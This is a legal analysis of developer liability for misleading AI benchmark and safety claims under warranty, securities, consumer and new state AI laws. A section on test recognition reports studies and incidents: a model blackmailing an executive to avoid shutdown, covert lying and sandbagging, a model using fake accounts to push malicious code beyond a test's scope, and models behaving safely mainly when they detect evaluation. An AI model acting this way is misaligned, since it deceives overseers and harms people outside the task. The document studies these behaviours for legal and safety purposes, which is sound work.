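People use the same chatbot to write poems, check contracts and repair software, so its ordinary purpose is hard to define. A developer would say the purpose is to give fluent, relevant answers that are sometimes wrong, and almost any current model does that. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, support this view. They warn that output "may not always be accurate" and forbid using output about a person for important decisions such as lending, hiring or medical treatment.

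A buyer would cite what the developer promotes as evidence of the model's ordinary purposes. If the launch announcement consists mostly of coding results, writing code is surely one of them, and a court could compare the model with others sold for coding at a similar price. But the warranty guarantees only a minimum, so a model advertised as the best and found to be average is still fit for its ordinary purpose.

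The buyer has a better chance in Case 5, because safety is part of fitness for most products. A model that refuses dangerous requests during tests but helps with them in use could be unfit for a school or a public help desk, though the difference may not matter to a laboratory that filters the model's output separately. As with the pickup trucks, the claim depends on how the hidden difference affects the product's users.

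Under section 2-315, goods must suit the buyer's particular purpose, rather than just their ordinary one, if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement to choose something suitable. Suppose a hospital tells a developer's sales team that it needs discharge letters summarised in Spanish, and the team recommends a model because of its score on an English medical exam. If the model cannot do the job, the developer is in breach even if the score was genuine. A bank cannot use this section if its own engineers chose the model from a leaderboard, because it relied on their judgement rather than the developer's.

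### Hosted models, free models and resellers

All these sections apply to goods, and most customers use AI models over the internet without receiving a copy. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that software can be goods, comparing it to a lecture, which becomes a good once someone prints it as a book. A hosted model is closer to the spoken lecture, because the customer receives only answers and the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI's business agreement gives customers "only a limited right to use the Services" and no ownership.

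The AI models that people pay for are often not goods. Downloadable models, such as Llama 4, look more like goods, but developers often give them away, and section 2-314 requires a contract of sale. A model built into a phone or a car is an easier case, because the buyer pays for a physical product.

Some courts apply the UCC to software by analogy, and Virginia and Maryland have adopted a separate statute on computer information that covers online access. Ordinary contract law also holds a service provider to its express promises. Doubt about whether an AI product counts as goods therefore weakens implied warranty claims much more than express ones.

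The next obstacle is *privity*, a direct contract between the claimant and the defendant, which many states require for implied warranties. The truck owners in *Biederman* had bought from dealers, so their ordinary merchantability claim against the manufacturer failed. Their claim about illegal driving survived only because a California consumer statute, the Song-Beverly Act, does not require privity. A subscriber who pays the developer directly has privity. A company that gets the model through a cloud provider, or inside another firm's product, may have no contract with the developer, and OpenAI's business agreement denies outsiders any rights under it. Courts are more willing to waive the privity requirement when the manufacturer's own advertising made an express promise.

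### What the developer's terms take back

Section 2-316 lets sellers disclaim implied warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, while "as is" normally excludes every implied warranty. According to the official comment published by the D.C. Council, buyers so commonly take merchantability for granted that excluding it risks surprising them. OpenAI's consumer terms meet these requirements in capital letters, providing the services "AS IS" and disclaiming merchantability, fitness for a particular purpose and satisfactory quality by name. A few states, including Massachusetts and Maine, do not allow such disclaimers for consumer goods, but a subscriber there would still have to show that a chatbot counts as goods.

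Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a disclaimer cannot reasonably be reconciled with the seller's promise, the disclaimer has no effect. According to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, express warranties rest on the "dickered", or negotiated, parts of a bargain, and a disclaimer in a standard form is incompatible with them. Sellers respond with a clause that makes the written contract the entire agreement, which can exclude a score given in an earlier advertisement or sales call. OpenAI's business agreement has such a clause.

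Yet the same agreement, in its May 2025 version, contains a warranty that might still cover the score. OpenAI promises that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as any documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A customer could argue that this includes a published model card. In case 4, the model on sale would not conform to a card that reported another version's score as its own. OpenAI would answer that "documentation" means instructions for using the product, and that a test result is a report about the past. The customer's reading is at least arguable, and courts tend to resolve ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract. If a court accepted that reading, the dispute about goods would be irrelevant, because the promise is in the contract itself.

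The agreement lets OpenAI update its services, but if an update materially reduces what they do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI also accepts no liability for anything it labels beta, preview or early access. A developer using such terms could launch a "preview" model with an impressive benchmark chart and give no warranty on the model.

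Even a customer that proves a breach may recover little. OpenAI's business agreement limits liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the liability. Suppose the bank pays $100,000 a month and discovers after ten months that it never received the version described in the model card. On a literal reading, the event was the first day's delivery. The bank had paid nothing before then, so the limit would be zero. The bank would argue that OpenAI promises conformity throughout the term and therefore broke its promise every month, which would raise the limit to as much as $1 million. Courts can refuse to apply a limit that leaves the buyer with no real remedy.

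The limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. What the developer knew is irrelevant to whether it broke the warranty, but could therefore determine how much it pays. Such a clause would still protect a developer in case 1, but might not protect one in case 2 or 4. The 12-month limit is still in the version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' archive, *OpenAI Business Terms*. For individuals, the limit is 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

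The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010) would make anyone who supplies software for money warrant that it has no material hidden defects the supplier knows about. Developers could not exclude this warranty. It would cover much of case 2 if a court accepted that contamination is a defect in the model and not just in its score. The *Principles* are only recommendations, though, and have had little influence on courts.

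### Conformity in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers both digital content and digital services, so European consumers do not have to argue about whether a chatbot counts as goods. The directive also applies when people provide personal data instead of paying money, so it could cover a free chatbot that uses conversations to train new models.

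Under the Directive, a product must match its contract and have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. Public statements, especially advertising, help determine what the consumer can reasonably expect, even when they come from companies further up the supply chain. A firm that resells a model can therefore be liable for the developer's benchmark claims.

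A public statement does not bind the seller if the seller proves one of three things: that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that someone had corrected the statement before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. The first defence does not cover a seller that knew of the statement but not that it was false, so it does not help the developer in case 1. The second would not help a company that admitted contamination on its research blog but left the score on its sales page.

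The Directive also requires the product to match any trial version or preview that the seller made available before the contract. This clearly covers a special version that the consumer tried on the developer's own website, but it is less certain whether it covers an entry on someone else's leaderboard. A shortfall from the general standard is excused only if the seller had specifically told the consumer about it and the consumer had expressly and separately accepted it.

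The consumer's first remedy is to have the product brought into conformity. In case 4, the developer could do this by supplying the version that earned the score, unless that was impossible or disproportionately expensive. In case 1, no such version exists, so the consumer would have to ask for a lower price or cancel the contract. The seller cannot contract out of these rules. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in Europe.

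The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 is similar but narrower. Paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, and courts assessing this must consider public statements by the seller or producer about the content's specific characteristics. The content must also match its description, even if it matches a trial version the consumer used first. Sellers cannot exclude these rights. However, the rights generally do not cover free chatbots, because the Act does not treat personal data as payment.

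A British court might also classify a hosted chatbot as a service, which only has to be provided with reasonable care and skill. That would help the developer in case 1 if it had searched its training data properly. But the Act turns anything a trader tells a consumer about a service into a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. A subscriber who chose a model because of its advertised 85% could rely on that rule, but would again have to argue whether the developer had promised a score or an ability.

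A European bank could again rely only on its contract. If the contract were with OpenAI, Irish law would govern it, and the bank's best hope would be the same promise about documentation that an American bank would use.

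## Claims made to investors

A shareholder in an AI developer has no contract for the model, so the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use offer no defence. Securities law applies instead, and it began to matter much more to the companies building the largest models in 2026. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as the owner of the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had lawyers working on a listing by September.

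Investors pay attention to benchmark scores. The research firm PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing Claude Opus 4.8's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro (69.2% to 58.6%). A benchmark score that analysts use in this way is probably material to investors.

### Rule 10b-5 and the share price

The main federal fraud rule for investors is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b-5, which prohibits material false statements and half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues has to prove:

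- a material misstatement or misleading omission;
- scienter;
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance;
- economic loss;
- *loss causation*, meaning that the misstatement caused the loss.

Most elements of a securities fraud claim resemble those of deceit, but reliance is much easier to prove. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court presumed that people who trade in a well-developed market rely on the share price, which reflects the company's public statements. An investor can therefore sue over a score in a model card they never opened, which a customer suing for deceit cannot do. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the score did not affect the price.

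Scienter is harder to establish at the start of the case. Under a 1995 statute, the complaint must state facts that make fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors normally cannot demand the company's documents until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The developer in case 1, which did not know about the contamination, should win at this stage. In case 2, investors would probably need help from someone who had worked with the training data.

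The rule also covers shares in private companies, but because these shares have no market price, investors have to prove that they relied on the claim itself. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed over 90% of purchases automatically. The true rate was allegedly close to zero, because contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Neither prosecutors nor the SEC have to prove that investors relied on a lie or lost money because of it. An invented figure is also harder to defend than a gamed score, because the developer did obtain the gamed score.

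### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

The most useful ruling for benchmark claims is *Shamoon v. General Motors*, which concerned Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise was valued at about $30 billion in 2021. In October 2023 a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled its fleet, and GM's share price fell. GM's investors sued over what both companies had said about the technology.

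Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in March 2025, in an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. At that stage she had to assume the investors' allegations were true.

Executives had called the taxis "fully driverless". The investors objected that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed this claim because GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car, and because Cruise and the press had disclosed the use of remote operators. A former Cruise chief executive had also said that the taxis ran with "the human out of the loop", and Kumar accepted that investors could take this to mean no human input at all. She dismissed that claim too, but only because the investors had not shown that he knew the statement was false.

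"Level 4" comes from a published scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and bring the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue. The investors alleged that Cruise's taxis often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, and that remote operators took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time. Kumar compared these allegations with the published definition and held that the "Level 4" statements were plausibly false.

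The investors' challenge to a third claim, that the taxis were "safer than a human driver", failed both tests. The investors had described erratic driving by Cruise's taxis but given no comparable facts about human drivers.

The "Level 4" claim went forward only against Cruise, its later chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer. Both executives allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, as well as briefings on the most serious safety problems. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received regular updates, but nothing in the complaint suggested that she had seen the facts that ruled out Level 4. In a benchmark case, investors would similarly need to show that the executive who announced the score had received the report on contamination.

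In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Cooley lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) argue that the court compared Cruise's public statements with its reports to regulators and found the differences enough to plead both falsity and scienter. The opinion gives those reports a smaller role. Kumar relied on internal reports for scienter about Level 4, and Cruise's dealings with regulators mattered mainly to a separate claim about the accident. Cruise had told journalists that the taxi stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging. It had told some regulators the truth but withheld the full video from others, and Kumar saw no legitimate reason for that. An AI developer could create similar evidence by giving a government evaluator a lower score than the one it publishes.

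The court has not decided whether anyone committed fraud. In June 2026 the investors asked for permission to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023).

### Whether a benchmark works like a standard

Pao and colleagues conclude that a company that adopts a term from a recognised standard turns what might have been puffery into a claim that a court can test. A benchmark score seems to work well as such a term, since the benchmark has fixed tasks and a scoring rule. If benchmark X allows one attempt per task and a developer took five, investors can quote X's rules against it, just as Cruise's investors quoted the definition of Level 4. They can also quote the rules in case 4, because the score belongs to a different version.

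The comparison does not hold in cases 1 and 2. "Level 4" describes what a car can do on the road, so failures there are evidence that the claim is false. A score of 85% describes one past test, so investors, like customers, would have to argue that it also implied something about performance on unseen questions. The developer could answer as GM did, by pointing out that it had always presented the number as a result on a named test.

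Investors would have a better argument if the benchmark's rules prohibited training on its questions. A developer that reports a score under those rules implies that it followed them. If it trained on the questions, that implication would be false even if the reported score were accurate. Many benchmarks have no such rule, or no way to enforce it.

Comparative claims are easier to check when they rest on benchmarks than when they rest on driving records. Cruise's investors could not say how erratically people drive, but a launch chart usually shows rival models' scores beside the developer's own.

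Pao and colleagues advise companies to describe their AI in plain, nontechnical language, because nobody can check such language against a definition. Cooley has a professional interest in this advice, since it is one of the firms working on OpenAI's listing. The advice has a commercial drawback, because PitchBook's analysts could not have cited a 10.6-point lead if the developers had published only nontechnical descriptions.

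### "We believe" and saying nothing

A developer can also try to protect itself by presenting a claim as an opinion. The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a supplier of drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if it contains a false fact or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. For example, "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company had never consulted a lawyer.

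The statement "We believe ours is the best coding model" may imply that the company has compared models fairly. If its engineers had found that the model's lead disappeared once they removed the contaminated questions, omitting that finding could make the opinion misleading.

Courts have still been lenient toward cautiously worded claims. In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a case against the software company GitLab, partly because its claims about AI began with phrases such as "we believe" and "we think". *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that three former employees had alleged problems with GitLab's AI but had not identified any feature that underperformed. Benchmark results would have given them specific evidence to cite.

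In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which made it less likely that the company had missed its deadlines through fraud. Such a warning helps a company defend predictions much more than claims about past results. Warning that "contamination may affect our scores" would not help a developer that already knew contamination had raised them. The Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened.

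A company faces less risk of liability to investors for staying silent than for making a misleading claim. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil and did not tell investors that new international shipping rules threatened demand for it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not *pure omissions*, where a company says nothing on a subject, even if another SEC rule required it to speak. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

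A developer that publishes no benchmark results therefore faces little risk under this rule. But if it publishes results for the eight benchmarks on which it leads and omits the two on which it trails, it has spoken about its model's performance, and investors can argue that it told a half-truth. The developer in case 3 faces the same argument over its discarded scores.

### The suits against Microsoft

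Investors have already sued a company for allegedly concealing poor benchmark results. On June 12, 2026, a Michigan pension fund brought a class action against Microsoft and several executives over Copilot, its AI assistant. InvestmentNews' *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI* reports that the complaint quotes chief executive Satya Nadella calling Copilot "best-in-class". Microsoft allegedly concealed, among other things, that its "flagship proprietary AI model ranked well below competitors on a number of benchmark tests", according to The D&O Diary, a blog about suits against company directors.

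The complaint accuses Microsoft of hiding poor benchmark scores, not of inflating good ones. That makes the benchmark allegation vulnerable under *Macquarie*, because Microsoft had no general duty to announce its ranking. The investors have to show that leaving out the ranking made one of Microsoft's statements misleading. "Best-in-class" is the obvious candidate, but Microsoft can call it puffery. It can also argue that the ranking concerned one of the models it had developed, not the Copilot product.

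The second difficulty is showing that the benchmark claims caused the fall in the share price. Microsoft's shares lost about 10% on January 29, 2026, erasing roughly $357 billion in market value, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending*. The evening before, Microsoft had reported slower cloud growth, heavy AI spending and fewer paying Copilot users than analysts expected. None of this news concerned benchmarks. If the rankings were already public, the share price presumably reflected them, and Kumar explained in the Cruise opinion that a disclosure must contain new information to have caused investors' loss.

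A gamed score would avoid both problems, because the company would have made a specific statement and investors would learn the truth only when someone exposed the gaming.

No judge appears to have ruled on the claims against Microsoft. The court appointed National Pension Service as lead plaintiff, along with its lawyers, on September 8, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The firm's summary focuses on Copilot's poor adoption and the harm to the cloud business and doesn't mention benchmarks, so the benchmark allegation may not be central as the case proceeds. Another shareholder suit accuses Microsoft's leaders of promoting the company's AI while the company violated copyright and fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*.

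The D&O Diary counted the June complaint as the twelfth AI-related securities class action of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted 16 for 2025. By either count, investors sued over AI about twice as often in the first half of 2026 as in 2025.

### Registration statements

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a *registration statement*, which describes the business and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if this document contained a material false statement when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove scienter and usually do not have to prove reliance. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

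Section 11 therefore protects investors as warranty law protects customers. If the developer in case 1 printed its 85% figure in a registration statement, its honest ignorance of the contamination would be no defence. Investors would still have to prove that the figure was misleading, which is as difficult as under Rule 10b-5. *Omnicare* was a section 11 case, so its protection for sincere opinions also applies. The rule in *Macquarie* does not apply, because section 11 expressly covers facts that a company was required to state but left out.

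The liability rule therefore depends on where a developer makes its claim.

| Where the claim appears | Main rule | Must the developer have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, such as those of Anthropic and SpaceX | Section 11 | No |
| Annual and quarterly reports, earnings calls | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or have been reckless |
| Model cards and launch posts | Rule 10b-5, if connected with trading in the shares | Yes, or have been reckless |
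| Presentations to private investors, as in the Nate case | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or have been reckless |

Model cards belong in the table because Rule 10b-5 covers more than financial documents. Kumar held that Cruise's statements to journalists were connected with trading in GM's shares, since analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. She cited an earlier ruling that technical claims in medical journals can meet this requirement if analysts read the journals. An annual report can also fall under the first row if the company later incorporates it into a registration statement.

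Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its registration statement, which was not yet effective. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes an expected sale of 825 million shares, including some owned by existing shareholders, at $70 to $78 each. In its front pages, Anthropic gives its public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That purpose is too general to test, but specific statements about how Anthropic evaluates its models could be challenged under section 11.

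The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the original filing treats failures of alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) as mostly ordinary business risks, and that it plays down the danger considerably. That criticism would not be enough for a lawsuit, because an investor has to identify a particular fact that is wrong or missing. An undisclosed internal test that contradicted a reassuring passage could be such a fact, and the investor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hide it.

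Section 11 also limits a buyer's damages, which are measured from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they opened on the stock exchange at $111.50. Someone who paid $111.50 and sold at $90 would have lost $21.50 a share and could recover none of it under section 11.

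### From a corrected score to a loss

Developers have corrected published results. In September 2025, Anthropic fixed wrong numbers for one test in the system card, a long form of model card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It later raised the risk rating in its February 2026 assessment of its models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A correction shows that the earlier claim was wrong, but not that anyone knew it at the time.

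Anthropic had no listed shares when it corrected the system card. Even if it had, the correction would probably not have helped investors prove a loss, because Anthropic had already published the right numbers on August 5 in a document about its next model. Investors would have had to look at the share price in August instead.

Suppose a listed developer in case 4 announces a score of 85% in March, knowing that the version on sale scores 78%. An investor buys 1,000 shares in June at $100. One evening in September, when the price is again $100, the developer admits the true score and also reports disappointing sales. The next day its shares fall to $88, while shares in similar companies fall by 2%.

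The investor has lost $12,000, but $2 of the $12 fall in each share matches the fall in similar companies. If an expert attributes another $7 to the sales figures, the correction accounts for the remaining $3, and the claim under Rule 10b-5 is worth $3,000. The investor could ask for more by arguing that sales were weak because customers had discovered that the model was worse than advertised. Someone who bought in June and sold in August would recover nothing, because the truth had not yet come out. Damages also cannot exceed the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If that average were $98, the investor could claim at most $2,000.

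Suppose instead that the 85% appeared in the registration statement, and that the investor bought the shares in the offering at $100 and sued when they were worth $88. Under section 11, the claim starts at the full $12,000, and the developer has to prove how much of the fall had other causes. This burden matters most if nobody can separate the effect of the correction from that of the sales figures. The developer could still deduct the $2 a share that matches the fall in similar companies, and would then owe $10,000. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would have to separate the two effects and might recover nothing.

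## Safety claims and the new laws on frontier AI

Investors and customers who sue over a benchmark score have bought something, but a person injured by an unsafe AI model may not have bought anything or read any of the developer's claims. Much of the law on misleading claims gives that person no right to sue. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what the largest developers must publish about safety, but usually the state, rather than the victim, enforces them.

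### How a safety claim differs from a capability claim

Safety claims are harder to prove than capability claims, because they are claims that a model will *not* do something, such as help with a biological weapon or sabotage the computers it works on. A few hundred successes go a long way towards proving that a model can do a task, but good test results never quite prove that it won't do something harmful, though they support the claim. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, by the same rule that applied to Pieces's hospital summaries. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar situations a day would fail about 300 times a day.

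Outsiders can rarely check a safety claim. A customer who doubts a coding score can rerun the benchmark, but testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires specialist knowledge and would probably break the developer's terms of use. Some risks also come from models that only the developer's staff can use, which outsiders cannot test.

Reliance is another problem, because deceit protects people who acted on a claim, and victims of an unsafe model may never have heard the claim. American law makes an exception for physical injury. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a third person who is physically harmed because the recipient relied on it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A girl alleged that a school administrator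 had molested her after his former employers recommended him warmly and left out earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. She had not read their letters, but the court let her sue because she alleged that the school district that hired him had relied on them.

The same rule could help a patient who was hurt because a hospital trusted a model's safety score. It would do little for the victims of a criminal who used the model to attack a water company, since the criminal did not choose the model for its safety.

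### Evidence that models recognise safety tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

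A model that can spot a test when asked to may not act on that knowledge. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

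In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work or deliberately doing badly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the researchers also found causal evidence that a model acts covertly less often when it is aware of being tested, and they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the fall. A developer that advertised the 0.4% figure without this caveat would be very close to case 5.

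The problem has persisted with newer models. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment.

A later dispute arose from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run it used fake accounts to press a real software developer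 to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because their training had improved or because they were aware of the test.

Anthropic could fairly object if someone quoted 9 in 43 as a failure rate for its products, because AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. The disagreement over the newer models is a bigger problem for a developer that wants to advertise progress. A private claimant would have trouble proving that test recognition explained the improvement, because experts disagree about it. The FTC would not have to prove it, because a developer that says its training made a model safer needs evidence that the model improved and that the training was the cause.

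### Case 5 and the defeat device nobody wrote

Suppose benchmark X in case 5 consists of 500 scenarios in which a model could do something dangerous. The model behaves safely in 425 of them, the advertised 85%. In 350 scenarios, its written reasoning includes a statement that the scenario looks like a test, and it behaves safely in 335 of those, or 96%. It behaves safely in 90 of the other 150, or 60%.

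Since customers are not running tests, 60% may be the better guide to what they will get. It is only a rough guide, because the scenarios that the model failed to recognise may have been harder in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The developer could get a better estimate by rewriting the same scenarios to look more realistic and running them again.

As in case 1, a claimant has to show that readers take the 85% to mean more than a test result. That should be easier here, because an engineer may treat a coding score as just a score, but nobody wants a model that is safe only while someone is testing it. The developer is also helped less by arguing that rival models recognise X just as often. Equal recognition would keep the ranking fair, as with ordinary low-tar cigarettes, but a school choosing a chatbot for children needs to know how often each one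 fails as well as which fails least.

The model in case 5 behaves like Volkswagen's cars, except that no one programmed it to. American car regulations define a defeat device mainly by its effect on emissions in normal driving, so regulators don't have to prove a motive. No equivalent rule exists for AI, and a customer who alleges deceit has to show that someone knew the claim was false.

If a model detected that it was being tested, that probably does not count as knowledge held by the company. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its agents know, but software is not a legal agent. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew of the mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer had known and intended. A developer's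 researchers do not write a trained model's behaviour line by line, so a court following this approach would have to examine what they had found out about it.

Once the developer has measured the gap between 96% and 60%, it is in much the same position as in case 2. Publishing 85% without mentioning the gap is then a half-truth, and somebody at the company knows it, although the developer may still argue that the people who measured the gap had nothing to do with the announcement. A developer that refuses to measure the gap would risk being accused of recklessness, because so much research on test recognition has been published.

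Disclosure helps if it matches what the developer knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Because this warning appears in a heading, it would be hard to accuse the company of hiding the possibility. But the word "may" would not protect a developer whose own figures already showed widespread test recognition.

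### What the new statutes prohibit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt to regulate safety claims. It prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. When they release a model, they must report the results of their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers can include this information in a system card or model card, so the documents in which they publish benchmark scores can now also serve as legally required disclosures.

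The ban covers only claims about large-scale risks. The statute's definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. If benchmark X in case 5 measures whether a model helps with biological weapons, a misleading claim about the score could break the law. If X measures how a model responds to a suicidal teenager, SB 53 would not cover the claim, however misleading, and parents would have to rely on consumer protection or injury law.

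Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the changes included an exception for statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception's second condition, reasonableness, makes it narrower than the defence of honest belief in the law of deceit. The tramway directors in *Derry v Peek* were not liable because they honestly believed what they said. Under SB 53, a developer that honestly believed its safety score could still be liable if the belief was unreasonable. The developer's defence in case 5 may therefore weaken as research on test recognition accumulates. Trusting a safety benchmark without checking for it was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

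| Law | Misleading statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | About catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the developer's framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | In safety filings to the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
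| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In information supplied at the European Commission's request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Only California's attorney general can collect the penalty under SB 53. Customers who have lost money might try suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue privately under that law. No court appears to have decided whether a violation of SB 53 can be the basis for such a suit.

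SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but these reports will reveal little about whether models recognize tests. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as an incident only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion is sensible, since researchers would otherwise have to report every test that succeeded in provoking deception. But a model that deceives only when it believes nobody is testing it might not be reported until it had done something serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own AI agents that had not triggered the law.

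New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and reports, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Pao and colleagues, a developer must alert the state within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send confidential summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. The attorney general will have both these summaries and the public model card, and could check whether the model card is more reassuring.

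A Connecticut statute, S.B. 5, could make it easier to prove what executives knew. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports of catastrophic risk. A chief executive who received these summaries, like the Cruise executives who allegedly received monthly reports, would find it difficult to claim that the researchers' warnings never reached senior management.

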